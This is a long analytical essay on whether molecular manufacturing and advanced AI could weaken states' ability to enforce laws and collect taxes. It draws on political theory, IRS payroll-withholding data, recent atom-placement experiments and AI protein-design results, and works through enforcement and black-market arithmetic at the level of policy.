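# Would advanced AI and molecular manufacturing weaken national sovereignty and state enforcement?

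## What does a state need in order to enforce its laws?

States enforce their laws by finding out what people do and making some of them stop, pay or comply. Since the 1980s, a small group of engineers, economists and political writers has argued over whether two technologies would take that ability away. One is molecular manufacturing, a proposed way of building goods molecule by molecule in a machine that might fit on a desk. The other is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do most skilled mental work. Some of these writers expect people to escape state control once they can make almost anything at home with expert help from machines. Others expect the same technologies to let governments watch everyone and rule without the soldiers, clerks and taxpayers rulers have always depended on. Both predictions depend on a view of how states enforce laws now.

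### The state and its sovereignty

The usual definition of a state comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) defined it as a community that successfully claims the "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. A state can meet this definition even though robbers also use force, because the monopoly is on the right to use it. Others have that right only with the state's permission, as a licensed security guard does. Weber added that force is neither the normal nor the only means of a state, and most people pay taxes and obey laws without ever meeting a police officer. Ruling a territory also takes a loyal staff and the material equipment of administration, and Weber traced the modern state to monarchs who took that equipment from the nobles who had owned it.

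Sovereignty is a looser term. Internal sovereignty is a state's ability to make and enforce rules within its territory, and external sovereignty is its independence from other states and outside powers. In *Rethinking the sovereign state model* (2001), the political scientist Stephen Krasner divides sovereignty into four kinds. The two internal kinds are domestic sovereignty, which covers the authorities inside a state and how well they control behaviour, and interdependence sovereignty, which is control over what crosses the border. The two external kinds are Vattelian sovereignty (named after the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel), which is freedom from outside authority, and international legal sovereignty, which is recognition by other states.

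A state can have one kind of sovereignty and lack another. Zaire kept its international recognition through the 1990s while its government lacked effective control at home. The eastern European states of the Cold War were also recognized, but the Soviet Union heavily influenced their institutions. Losing one kind of control can also weaken another. Krasner observed that a government that cannot stop drugs at the border will probably not stop people from using them inside it. This link matters for home production because goods that people make at home never cross a border.

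Krasner also called the common talk of eroding sovereignty "historically myopic", because states never had a golden age of full control. In a later article, *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again* (2013), he estimated that a quarter to a third of generally recognised states lack effective domestic or Vattelian sovereignty. A prediction that some machine will "end sovereignty" therefore needs a baseline, since many governments have less sovereignty to lose than the phrase suggests.

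### What a capable state can do

State capacity is what a government can do in practice, whatever its laws require. The political scientists Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman divide it into three abilities: raising revenue, using force, and administering. Their 2021 paper, *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, found that the three are strongly interrelated across countries, which makes sense because police cost money and tax collectors need records.

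A state's capacity to enforce its laws is distinct from tyranny. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguished two kinds of power that people can mean by "a strong state". Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the ability to reach into society and carry out decisions across the whole territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he wished with any subject, but had trouble reaching those who lived far from court. By contrast, the leaders of a modern democracy cannot openly seize an opponent's house, but their officials can tax wages at source, call up records on almost anyone, and enforce a decision within the day nearly anywhere in the country.

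Mann argued that infrastructural power has grown over the long run, while despotic power has fluctuated without a trend. He credited the growth to techniques such as literacy, coinage, standard weights and faster communication, and noted that none of them belongs to the state alone. Merchants used the same roads and ledgers as tax collectors. Much of the argument about AI and molecular manufacturing is about whether governments or the people they govern would gain more from these technologies.

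### Four steps, and the shortcut through employers

Enforcing a law against a person takes four steps. Officials have to observe that something happened, identify who did it, reach that person or their property, and compel them to comply. If any step fails, the law isn't enforced. The early internet made the first two steps difficult. In Harvard Magazine's *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the legal scholar explained that its basic protocols moved data without regard to what the data contained or who had really sent it, so governments struggled to regulate either.

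Income tax shows all four steps working. In fiscal year 2025 the US Internal Revenue Service collected more than $5.3 trillion and processed almost 162.8 million individual returns (IRS, 2026). According to IRS workforce figures, the agency had 95,226 full-time equivalent positions and spent $19.0 billion. That is one position for about every 1,700 individual returns, and roughly 36 cents spent for every $100 collected.

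Employers make those ratios possible. *IRS Data Affirms Payroll's Vital Role in Nation's Tax System* (Mariani, 2026), a summary for a payroll trade body, reports that employers sent in more than $3.5 trillion of the total, almost 67%. About $1.95 trillion of this was income tax withheld from wages. Total individual income tax was $2.9 trillion before refunds, according to the IRS's *Returns filed, taxes collected and refunds issued*, so employers withheld about two-thirds of it before paying their workers.

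The employer reports each worker's wages to the IRS under the worker's name and tax number, so the agency can observe the income and identify the earner without sending anyone to look. The money is within reach because it sits in the employer's payroll account before payday. The employer deducts the tax before paying the worker, so the worker has no tax payment to refuse. The state can still use the force Weber described, but mainly against the employer, who has premises, a bank account and books that an inspector can open. When window cleaners take cash, the IRS has to observe the income, identify the earner, reach the money and overcome any refusal separately for each of them.

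Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016) argue in *Why can modern governments tax so much?* that a large firm cannot keep tax fraud secret, even if its workers agree to take part, because any one of them may reveal it out of anger, carelessness or conscience. Suppose each worker independently has a 1% chance of exposing the fraud in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is about 95% with five workers, but less than 1% with 500. The state can get the information it needs because firms are large and need accurate records, and it would lose both advantages if work moved into very small units.

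The compliance figures fit this account. Barry Johnson (2026), in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, notes that Americans report wages and salaries with 99% accuracy, while the net misreporting rate is about 55% for income on which third parties report little or nothing. People who want to hide income may choose cash trades, so this isn't a controlled comparison, and the underlying audits cover tax years 2014 to 2016. Still, a gap that wide is hard to explain by differences in honesty. The IRS also finds that compliance is higher when a third party reports the income, and higher still when the third party also withholds the tax, which suggests that access to the money improves compliance beyond what observing it achieves.

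Historical evidence supports this. Jensen (2022), in *Employment Structure and the Rise of the Modern Tax System*, assembled data on 100 countries, with long series for the United States and Mexico, and found that income tax extends further down the income scale as more people become employees. This suggests that the modern tax state developed as payroll employment grew.

An employer is thus a point of control, meaning a place, firm or device through which many people's activity passes. A state can govern a large population by supervising a few such points. Banks, ports, pharmacies, telephone networks and factories serve the same purpose. A government that wants cleaner car exhausts, for example, can regulate a few dozen manufacturers and leave millions of garages mostly alone. The arrangement is cheap and mostly peaceful, but it depends on people continuing to pass through these points.

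### Molecular manufacturing, nanofactories and personal production

Chemists mostly make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random under conditions that favour the product they want. Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, would use machines to position molecules and control which bonds form. Its central operation, mechanosynthesis, presses molecules together at a chosen spot so that a chosen bond forms there. Repeating this enough times would build a solid object with nearly every atom in its planned place. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler did the most to develop the idea, which he took up from a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman.

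A nanofactory would do this on a useful scale. Proponents imagine a sealed box, perhaps small enough for a desktop, that takes in simple chemicals, electricity and a design file. Tiny devices inside would make small parts, and larger devices would join those into bigger parts, and eventually into a finished product. If a nanofactory could make another nanofactory, the machines could spread quickly, limited mainly by raw materials, energy and designs. Nobody has built even a crude nanofactory, and chemists have disputed whether anyone could.

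Personal production means making goods at home, or in a small group, that once needed factories and supply chains. A nanofactory would be its extreme form, but 3D printers and home workshops are already weak versions, so parts of the argument can be tested against what people have actually done. A state's ability to control personal production depends heavily on the inputs. The state can exert control through the supplier if a home machine runs only on one supplier's cartridges, but it needs another point of control if the machine runs on air, water and cheap bulk chemicals.

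### What AI can do in December 2026

Of the two technologies, only AI exists today. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), a survey of how AI might affect government, cited a model that solved 49% of a set of real software-engineering tasks and a system that had matched a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those results are now far out of date. By December 2026 the strongest models work as agents, carrying out long chains of actions with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved open problems in mathematics. More than a billion people use AI. Where the models run matters a great deal for enforcement. A company that serves a model from its own data centres can monitor its customers and refuse to serve them, which makes it a point of control. Anyone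 can download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and run it on their own machines. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest closed ones.

### The narrow corridor

Whether weaker enforcement would be a loss depends on the balance of power between state and society that a country starts with. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson describe freedom as a narrow corridor, the range in which state and society are each strong enough to check the other. In Bullock and colleagues' account, a country outside the corridor has either a despotic Leviathan, a state that society cannot check, or an absent Leviathan, a state too weak to keep order, provide basic services or protect rights. ("Leviathan" was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the all-powerful state.) The corridor is narrow because officials and social groups both keep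 trying to expand their power, and because new technology can shift the balance between them before institutions adapt.

A state can have little of one kind of power and plenty of another. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, compared Switzerland with Afghanistan. Both countries have mountains, strong local loyalties and a limited central government. But Swiss cantons operate within a dependable legal order, while Afghan governments have faced a constant threat of organised violence. In Mann's terms, Switzerland has little despotic power and plenty of infrastructural power, while Afghanistan's governments have been short of infrastructural power. Mann also suggested that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union gave up some reach into society in exchange for despotic power, and that Britain, with its participatory politics,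 mobilised its people more fully in the Second World War. He thought this probable but did not measure it. It fits the corridor's central claim that a strong society can make a state more capable.

The corridor is a metaphor without units, so a government cannot use it to measure how close it is to either wall. Bullock and colleagues accept that the balance point differs between societies. Pushes toward opposite walls also may not cancel out. Within the same decade, a state could become able to read every message and still be unable to stop a private workshop.

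### A short history of the question

Drexler's 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*, is remembered mostly for its runaway replicating machines. In it, he also worried about what governments might do once machines could replace the people they rule.

During the 1990s the discussion moved to internet mailing lists. The Extropians were techno-libertarians who argued there about life extension, superintelligent machines and new forms of government. According to Hammond, they included Drexler, the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, and the digital-money pioneers Hal Finney and Nick Szabo. The cypherpunks, programmers whose own list started in 1992 and had some of the same members, had a more immediate plan that required no new physics. They wrote and spread encryption software, expecting it to hide private speech and payments from officials.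 They were trying to undermine two of the four steps, observation and identification.

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002 to study how desktop nanofactories would affect security, trade and law. By 2005 it had organised a task force of more than 50 people from various fields. Phoenix and Treder worried about cheap weapons that anyone could hide, and about governments that might become oppressive in trying to stop them.

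The question came up again in 2023, this time mainly about AI. That August, Hammond argued that AI would probably weaken liberal governments relative to the rest of society and tempt other governments to seek total control. Two years later, he and his co-authors extended the argument to public administration. By then, nanofactories received less attention because the new writers could focus on AI, which already worked.

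## How close is molecular manufacturing?

So far, molecular manufacturing is limited to individual, controlled reactions. In 2026 a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, bonded carbon atoms to silicon two at a time, at spots chosen in advance. It worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, near absolute zero. Its largest carbon pattern has 18 atoms, while a kilogram of carbon has about 5×10²⁵. Advocates of nanofactories expect to close that gap with molecular machines that build more machines, but nobody has built such a machine yet.

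### From reactions to products

In a nanofactory, each tool would be a molecule holding a reactive fragment of a few atoms at its tip. A mechanism would press the tool against a chosen spot on the workpiece until the fragment bonded there, then pull the tool away, leaving the fragment behind. Another mechanism would reload it while the workpiece moved to the next tool, like a car body on an assembly line. All this would happen in a vacuum, because a stray molecule of water or oxygen could react with an exposed fragment.

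Making one small part, such as a block, a rod or a gear, would take thousands or millions of these steps. If each later stage joined eight cubes into one cube twice as wide, about 20 stages would turn blocks 100 nanometres wide into a product 10 centimetres wide. (A nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre.) Most of the steps come at the start, where machines place atoms. The last stages would look much like ordinary factory assembly.

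If each of those machines placed a million atoms a second, making a kilogram of carbon goods a day would take about 6×10¹⁴ of them. Even at a ten-thousandth of a cent each, they would cost around $600 million, far too much for a household appliance. They would be much cheaper if they could copy themselves. Starting from one machine, 49 doublings would produce roughly the number needed. A machine made of a billion atoms could place enough atoms for a copy in about 17 minutes, so all 49 doublings would take about 14 hours. The whole set would weigh about 12 grams.

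This estimate leaves out mistakes, waste heat and the supply of raw material, so the real figure would be worse. Even so, the first machine could cost billions without making later ones expensive. The machines could double in number while fixed inside a box and controlled by a computer outside it, so they wouldn't have to move around freely or carry their own instructions.

### Drexler against Smalley

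The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule C₆₀, thought that even the first step was impossible. He wrote in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group Drexler chaired, later quoted those words against him. Smalley thought real fingers would be too fat, because several atoms take part in a reaction at once and there is no room for a separate finger on each. He also thought they would be too sticky, because a finger that grips an atom has bonded to it and may not let go.

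Drexler replied in an open letter in April 2003 that Smalley had misrepresented his work. His proposed assemblers would guide reactions by positioning reactive molecules, without needing "fingers" to hold each atom separately. His best evidence was the ribosome, the structure in living cells that joins amino acids in a programmed order without such fingers.

Smalley gave his best answer that December, in an exchange published in *Chemical & Engineering News* as Baum's *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003). He argued that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that water-based chemistry cannot make materials such as steel or crystalline silicon. Anyone proposing to work without water would have to name another chemistry that offered the same control. Drexler was still disputing this in June 2004, when he wrote in a letter reprinted in the Foresight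 Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. His criticism was fair, but neither man had an experiment that settled the matter.

### Placing carbon two atoms at a time

The experiments since then have mostly used the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip within about a nanometre of a surface and measures the current across the gap. For more than three decades researchers have also used the tip to move atoms, mostly sideways. Setting an atom down from the tip is harder, because contact can reshape the tip and the operator usually doesn't know how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged.

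A group at the University of Nottingham has struggled with this problem for years. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) report setting down five copper atoms one after another, but they say such reliable runs are the exception in their experience. Often the first single atom is followed by a clump. They add that other groups have transferred atoms much more consistently, over hundreds of events.

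CBN got round the problem by swapping the roles of the tip and the surface. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) replaced the sharp tip with a silicon probe that ends in a flat terrace tens of nanometres wide. They scattered tall molecules thinly over the surface below it. Each upright molecule acts as a sharp tip pointing at the probe, so the researchers can map the terrace and build on it. When they have used up one molecule, they move the probe to another.

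The molecule has three legs, a rigid cage for a body, and two carbon atoms at its tip, capped with iodine for protection. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and leaves the carbon highly reactive. The researchers then set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical motion drives the reaction, and move the probe towards the molecule and back. If nothing happens, they bring the probe 50 picometres closer, less than half the length of the carbon pair, and check again. In their first test, in December 2025, the molecule pulled a single chosen hydrogen atom off the probe in 27 of 28 trials.

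By May 2026 the company could add atoms as well as remove them. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms on hydrogen-coated silicon, where carbon has few places to bond. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms to open a site, pressed the tool's carbon pair against it and withdrew the tool. The pair stayed on the silicon in 184 of 197 tries, or 93%. They placed nine pairs in an X-shaped pattern of 18 atoms. Single pairs kept cold showed no visible change for days to weeks.

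The researchers also pressed a second pair onto one already in place, producing a chain of four carbon atoms that nobody had reported before. Making two of these chains side by side takes four transfers. The first is the 93% step, and the other three succeeded in 71 of 73, 45 of 49 and 27 of 32 tries. Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. In nine of the 351 total attempts, the tool removed a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving carbon. Eleven other failures were one-off results that the researchers could not explain.

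The hydrogen coat mattered a great deal. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that on bare silicon the same tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 tries, and often tore out a silicon atom instead. This is close to Smalley's sticky finger. As the probe withdraws, the carbon pair is bonded to both the tool and the silicon, so a bond has to break. In CBN's calculations, the bond to the tool is only about 1% stronger than the bond to the silicon, yet on the prepared surface the bond to the tool usually breaks.

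The same paper offers a partial answer to Smalley. Blue and colleagues made a new tool with shorter legs and a carbon atom in place of the germanium atom that had held the carbon pair. It gripped so well that it pulled out silicon in all 63 tries at 4 kelvin and all 100 tries at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. So stickiness is a real problem, but chemists can adjust it through their choice of tool and surface. The evidence against Smalley's argument about water is stronger, since all these reactions took place in a vacuum.

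All three CBN papers come from one company that wants to sell the technology, has filed patents on it and keeps its underlying data private. Its researchers use microscope images and matching simulations to infer what they have built. They have several lines of evidence for the carbon pairs and have reproduced their results consistently, but the case would be much stronger if a second laboratory reproduced them with its own tools.

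### The gap in numbers

At two atoms a second, a kilogram of carbon would take about 8×10¹⁷ years, or nearly 60 million times the age of the universe. CBN's actual rate is slower, because its researchers stop to take an image after each 50-picometre change in depth. Other methods are much faster, but at easier jobs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Researchers reprogram materials quickly rearranging their atoms* describes a technique that moves tens of thousands of atoms in minutes at room temperature, perhaps a hundred a second. But it rearranges atoms inside an existing material, and at that speed a kilogram would still take more than 10¹⁶ years. No plausible improvement to a single tip would bring it close to a factory's output, which is why the 49 doublings matter so much.

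The other problem is mistakes. If each step succeeds 93% of the time, a sequence of 100 steps finishes without a mistake about 0.07% of the time. For an even chance of finishing a part that takes a million steps, each step would have to succeed 99.99993% of the time. The new silicon-removing tool has succeeded in all 163 tries, but a tool that fails 1% of the time would have about a one-in-five chance of doing the same. Showing an error rate of one in a million takes millions of trials, which would require a much faster machine.

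These figures assume that a single mistake ruins the part. If the operator can spot and undo a mistake, it only causes a delay. CBN's researchers already inspect the site after each attempt, and Blue and colleagues removed a stray silicon atom that one step had left on the surface. A carbon pair that has bonded in the wrong place may be harder to remove. The most important number for a nanofactory is therefore the rate of irreparable mistakes, and a few hundred attempts are too few to estimate it precisely.

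CBN also lacks some of the machinery a factory would need. Each of its carbon-placing tools works only once, whereas a factory would have to reload them. Its carbon structures are short chains lying across a silicon surface, with no moving parts. Most importantly, it has not used one of its tools to build another, so the first of the 49 doublings has not happened yet.

The work needs ultra-high vacuum, extreme cold and custom microscopes, so a government worried about enforcement could easily find a workshop doing it. The Canadian government helped fund this one, along with the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints banknotes and passports.

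### Where AI helps

AI has made the most progress on a different route to molecular machines, which is designing proteins. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected engineered proteins to help build the first assemblers. Cells already make proteins cheaply from a genetic sequence, and many proteins fold into shape by themselves. The difficulty is finding a sequence whose protein will fold into the shape an engineer wants.

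General-purpose AI models can now do much of this work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its models could design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code. For one laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets, while specialized models supplied the sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reported that 35 of the 322 candidates attached to their target. More than half of those 35 were for the same target, and predicting a protein's complete structure remained a clear weakness.

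An AI agent that can use the specialized models does better. In *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, Shanehsazzadeh (2026) gave Anthropic's models a long set of written instructions, a computing budget and one or two days. They chose the binding site on each target, installed the design software and ranked the results, with no human help on design decisions. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. For one protein, 28 of 90 designs worked, compared with 9 of 245 in an earlier open competition.

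But manufacturing requires much more than attaching to a target. A protein assembler would have to repeatedly hold a reactive fragment, move it to a chosen place and release it there, which neither set of tests covered. Proteins also normally work in water, where the bare carbon tools CBN uses would not last long. Protein machines might still build a tougher second generation of machines, as Drexler hoped, but that would be a separate achievement from designing a protein that attaches to a target.

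AI can also run the microscopes. *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025) describes a system that learned to slide carbon monoxide molecules across copper into planned patterns. In *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to prepare a microscope tip sharp enough to show individual atoms, a task that can take an expert hours. After some training from a human operator, GPT-5.6 Sol did it unaided in 71 minutes. Claude Opus 5 did it in 116 minutes, also unaided, on a microscope with a jammed positioning motor.

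The agents had more trouble with faults they couldn't see. When the researchers secretly installed a bent tip, the agent noticed that something was wrong but never worked out what. The human who took over couldn't get a clear image either. In another run, the agent found only dirty surface and recommended replacing the tip. A human instead turned the sample by 120 degrees, which the agent couldn't do, and the agent then finished in 29 minutes. Newer models may diagnose such faults better, but they would still need a person to make physical adjustments, or a microscope with more motors.

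AI may save the most time by designing better tools. CBN switched from a tool that placed carbon unreliably to one that removed silicon consistently, and there are a great many other molecules to try. AI could search them far faster than chemists can. Its results would still need testing, because current calculations cannot reliably predict which of two nearly equal bonds will break, and each experiment takes time on a very cold microscope. AI could plausibly take years off the work. But forecasters have no growth rate to extrapolate until some machine has copied itself at least once, and any date for the first nanofactory is a guess for now.

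## Why would home production make laws harder to enforce?

Suppose that someone does build a nanofactory, and that households can eventually buy one for about the price of a high-end refrigerator. A government that bans an unsafe heater today can send inspectors to the factories that make heaters, the ports that receive them and the shops that sell them. If people made heaters at home, inspectors would have none of these places to visit. The argument that home production weakens law enforcement has five steps:

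1. States enforce many laws where people make, ship or sell goods, because a few such places serve a great many users.
2. A person who makes something at home with a nanofactory bypasses all of these places.
3. The state can then no longer intercept the object, so it has to ban the design file that tells a machine how to make it.
4. Anyone can copy a file at almost no cost and send it anywhere.
5. To stop people from making the object, the state therefore has to find out what they are doing at home.

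Illegal drugs show how much control a state could lose. In *From The Enlightenment to N-Lightenment* (2006), the criminologist and former police officer Michael Buerger recalled that less than twenty years earlier, making crystal methamphetamine took a chemist, a well-equipped laboratory and a criminal organisation. By 2006 people were making it in garages and campers, but they still needed ingredients such as pseudoephedrine, a decongestant whose sale the state can restrict. A nanofactory would need only simple chemicals containing carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen, the elements in methamphetamine, so officials would have no special ingredient to control. Buerger saw some benefit, since gangs would have no supply routes to fight over and addicts would have less reason to steal, but he still expected addiction to get worse.

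New York has already extended its gun laws to cover digital files as well as the guns themselves. According to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026), a law the governor signed in May makes it a crime to unlawfully possess, sell or share blueprints for printing illegal guns.

Music companies faced the copying problem first. The law professor Deven Desai, in *Patents, Meet Napster*, compared the effect of home 3D printers on patents with the effect of MP3 files on copyright. Storch (2015), in *3-D Printing Your Way Down the Garden Path*, warned manufacturers that they rely on being the only ones who can make their products efficiently, as record companies once did. Record companies could sue because they had money and could show a loss. But nobody will sue over a copied recipe for methamphetamine, and Buerger expected enforcement in such cases to fall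 to underfunded public agencies.

The fifth step doesn't strictly follow from the others, because a state could abandon the law, watch the networks that carry the files, or control the machines and their ingredients. Sending inspectors into homes is the most direct option, but it would be difficult, as some arithmetic shows.

### Fifty factories or 50 million homes

Suppose an agency can carry out 10,000 inspections a year. If 50 factories make a product, inspectors can visit each one 200 times a year. If 50 million households make it, inspectors can visit each one only once every 5,000 years on average.

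Suppose a household gains $500 by breaking the rule and pays a $100,000 penalty if an inspector catches it. People who think only about money will obey if the chance of getting caught is at least 0.5%, because 0.5% of $100,000 is $500. At 0.02%, the expected penalty is only $20, so the agency would need 25 times as many inspections, or 250,000 a year, to deter them. It could instead raise the penalty to $2.5 million, but few households could pay that.

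The main difficulty with inspections is that most visits would be to people who had done nothing wrong. Cost is a smaller problem. At $1,000 a visit, 250,000 inspections would cost $250 million, about 1.3% of what the Internal Revenue Service spent in 2025. The figure of 250,000 assumes that inspectors always find what they are looking for. If they found only one offence in ten, they would have to search 2.5 million homes a year, or one in every 20.

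Law enforcers would also lose most of their informants. If each person involved had a 1% chance of exposing the offence each year, as in the earlier tax-fraud example, a couple breaking the law at home would have a 98% chance of keeping it secret in any given year.

But inspectors rarely choose targets at random. If tips, purchases or downloads let officials narrow their search to 2 million households that included all the offenders, 10,000 visits a year would give each household a 0.5% chance of inspection, which could deter people without hiring more inspectors. Officials would need to know a good deal about the other 48 million households to rule them out, which gives governments a reason to expand surveillance. Enforcement would be much easier if people used neighbourhood workshops, because the same number of visits would give each of 50,000 workshops a 20% chance of inspection every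 year.

Many people would also obey without making that calculation. If only 1% of households broke the rule, there would be 500,000 offenders, and random inspections would catch about 100 of them a year. A government could tolerate that many people making counterfeit shoes, but not weapons of mass murder.

### How restrictions could feed a black market

Phoenix, who founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) with Treder, argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003) that nanofactories would be self-contained, extremely valuable and easy to hide, so governments would struggle to prevent a black market in them. He expected the trade to grow if companies charged far more than their goods cost to make. If high prices or security rules kept people from getting cheap water filters or mosquito nets, they would have a strong reason to steal the technology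 or break its locks.

Treder (2005), in *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, warned that excessive restrictions could encourage a black market in unsafe machines, while weak restrictions could let small groups make terrorist tools. In press material on Nanotechnology Now, CRN added that illegal suppliers would serve criminals as well as ordinary customers, which could push governments into further repression.

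People could be strongly tempted to copy household manufacturing machines. In *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2006) imagined a 10-kilogram device that made a kilogram of goods an hour and might cost $10 to make and sell for $4,400. He assumed that manufacturers would stop it from copying itself, since customers who could make their own machines would have no reason to buy more. But someone with an unlocked machine could sell copies for $500 each, saving every buyer $3,900 and still making a large profit.

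A 10-kilogram machine that produced a kilogram an hour would take 10 hours to copy itself. If every machine kept copying, one would become more than 50 million in about 11 days, and police who seized nine out of ten would set the growth back by only about 33 hours. Real smugglers would be much slower, because they would have to find customers and deliver heavy boxes.

CRN's account of growing repression depends on how many people want what the state withholds. If legal machines could cheaply make nearly everything a household needs, few ordinary people would buy on the black market. The argument is therefore a stronger case against high prices and broad bans than against banning a short list of products. CRN's forecasts were poor (Treder thought molecular manufacturing would almost certainly exist by 2020), but the argument about black markets doesn't depend on when the technology arrives.

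### Taxing goods that nobody sells

Home production could also reduce tax revenue. Governments can tax online sales, but *A coming blow for state budgets?* points out that there is no sale to tax when people print the same item themselves. *The 3D Economy* (2014), from the libertarian magazine Reason, predicted that printing everyday household goods would shrink government more than printing guns would, partly by reducing sales tax revenue.

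A state could lose most of its sales tax revenue from goods that people start making at home, even if everyone reported what they made. Freitas estimated that home-made goods would cost about $1 a kilogram: 70 cents for raw materials, 10 cents for the machine, and 20 cents for taxes, licences and financing. He put the price of good shoes at about $100 a kilogram. An 8% sales tax on a one-kilogram pair now brings in $8. If the owner made the shoes for $1 and reported them, the same tax would bring in 8 cents.

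The owner would have $99 left, though, and would probably spend much of it on something else, which Freitas expected to be services. He assumed that over 20 years the price of durable goods would fall 100-fold and the price of food and other nondurables fivefold, while services became 4% more expensive each year. Services would then grow from 58% of American consumer spending to about 95%, or to 91% if their prices stayed flat. A government could therefore recover much of its lost revenue by taxing services, although many American states tax few of them now and would have to change their laws.

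Income tax is a bigger worry, because the state depends on employers to collect most of it. Freitas thought that home production could affect up to 40% of workers, mainly in manufacturing, farming and retail. Those who moved to service companies would still have tax withheld by their employers. If they worked for themselves or stopped working, the state would lose both the withheld tax and the employer's reports, just as more people needed its help. Freitas was fairly relaxed about this. He expected the government to give money to people who lost their jobs, and calculated that falling prices would offset the resulting inflation.

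Poorer countries could also lose revenue, because import duties can be an important source of it for them. The World Economic Forum's *Would a digital border tax slow down adoption of 3D printing?* (2020) notes that governments charge no customs duty on 3D printing files. The South Centre's *3D Printing* cites an estimate that developing countries lost $56 billion in tariffs between 2017 and 2020 on 49 kinds of product that people can send digitally. But those products include films, music and video games, so the estimate is a poor guide to what home manufacturing would cost.

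Trade data don't yet show that 3D printing is reducing trade. The OECD's *3D printing and international trade* found that an extra $14,000 in imports of 3D printers was associated with an extra $3.3 million in exports of goods that such printers can make. The printers probably didn't cause most of that increase, since countries with growing manufacturing sectors buy more equipment of every kind, but the result is evidence against the idea that printing is already replacing trade. According to the World Economic Forum, 3D printing brought in less than 0.1% of the world's manufacturing revenue in 2018.

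### What the machines would have to do

The effect on enforcement would depend on how good the machines are. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson describes five possible futures, each adding an assumption to the one before. He doesn't analyse law enforcement, but his assumptions have fairly clear consequences for it.

| Scenario | Added assumption | Likely effect on enforcement |
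|---|---|---|
| Atomic precision | Manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them | Little change, because factories remain |
| General plants | General-purpose plants replace most specialised ones | Inspectors must check plants that can switch products quickly |
| Local production | Small automated plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing | Many goods no longer pass through ports or shops |
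| Over-capacity | Local plants are so cheap that they usually stand idle | A banned item costs its maker little beyond materials and energy |
| Self-reproduction | A plant can copy itself in much less than a year | One unlocked machine can supply many others |

Hanson compared general-purpose manufacturing plants with computers, which replaced most specialised signal processors even though those were faster and used less energy. Computers won because mass production made them cheap and programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. A general-purpose plant would need similar advantages to outcompete a factory that made only shoes. To be used in homes, it would also have to run, diagnose faults and repair itself with almost no human help.

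Today's 3D printers don't meet these conditions. The World Bank's *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade* concludes that they cannot beat ordinary factories at making simple items in bulk, and predicts that companies and countries will keep specialising. A nanofactory might do better, but large plants could still produce goods more cheaply if they used less energy, wasted less material or paid less for their inputs. Households would then make a few things for themselves and buy the rest, as they do now.

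The tax argument depends on most of Hanson's assumptions, because a government loses a large part of its revenue only if home production is cheap enough to replace ordinary shopping. The argument about banned goods depends on far fewer. Someone who can't legally buy a gun may be willing to pay ten times the factory price for a home-made one, so a machine too slow and wasteful for making ordinary goods could still undermine a gun law.

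### What a state could still control

A nanofactory would still need raw materials. Freitas expected households to receive them by pipe, as they receive natural gas, and a government could regulate the company that owned the pipes. But a meter records only how much material a household uses. His machine would make about 4,400 kilograms of goods a year, so a one-kilogram illegal item would add about 0.02% to the total. Officials could more easily control products that need unusual elements. A nanofactory cannot turn one element into another, so its owner would still have to get uranium from someone who had it.

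Some people might make their own feedstock from air and water. Freitas thought governments could ban the necessary equipment because it might help someone build runaway replicators, and that they might even treat unauthorised construction as terrorism. Such a ban would keep people dependent on piped feedstock, but officials would have to enforce it inside homes, which they had hoped to avoid.

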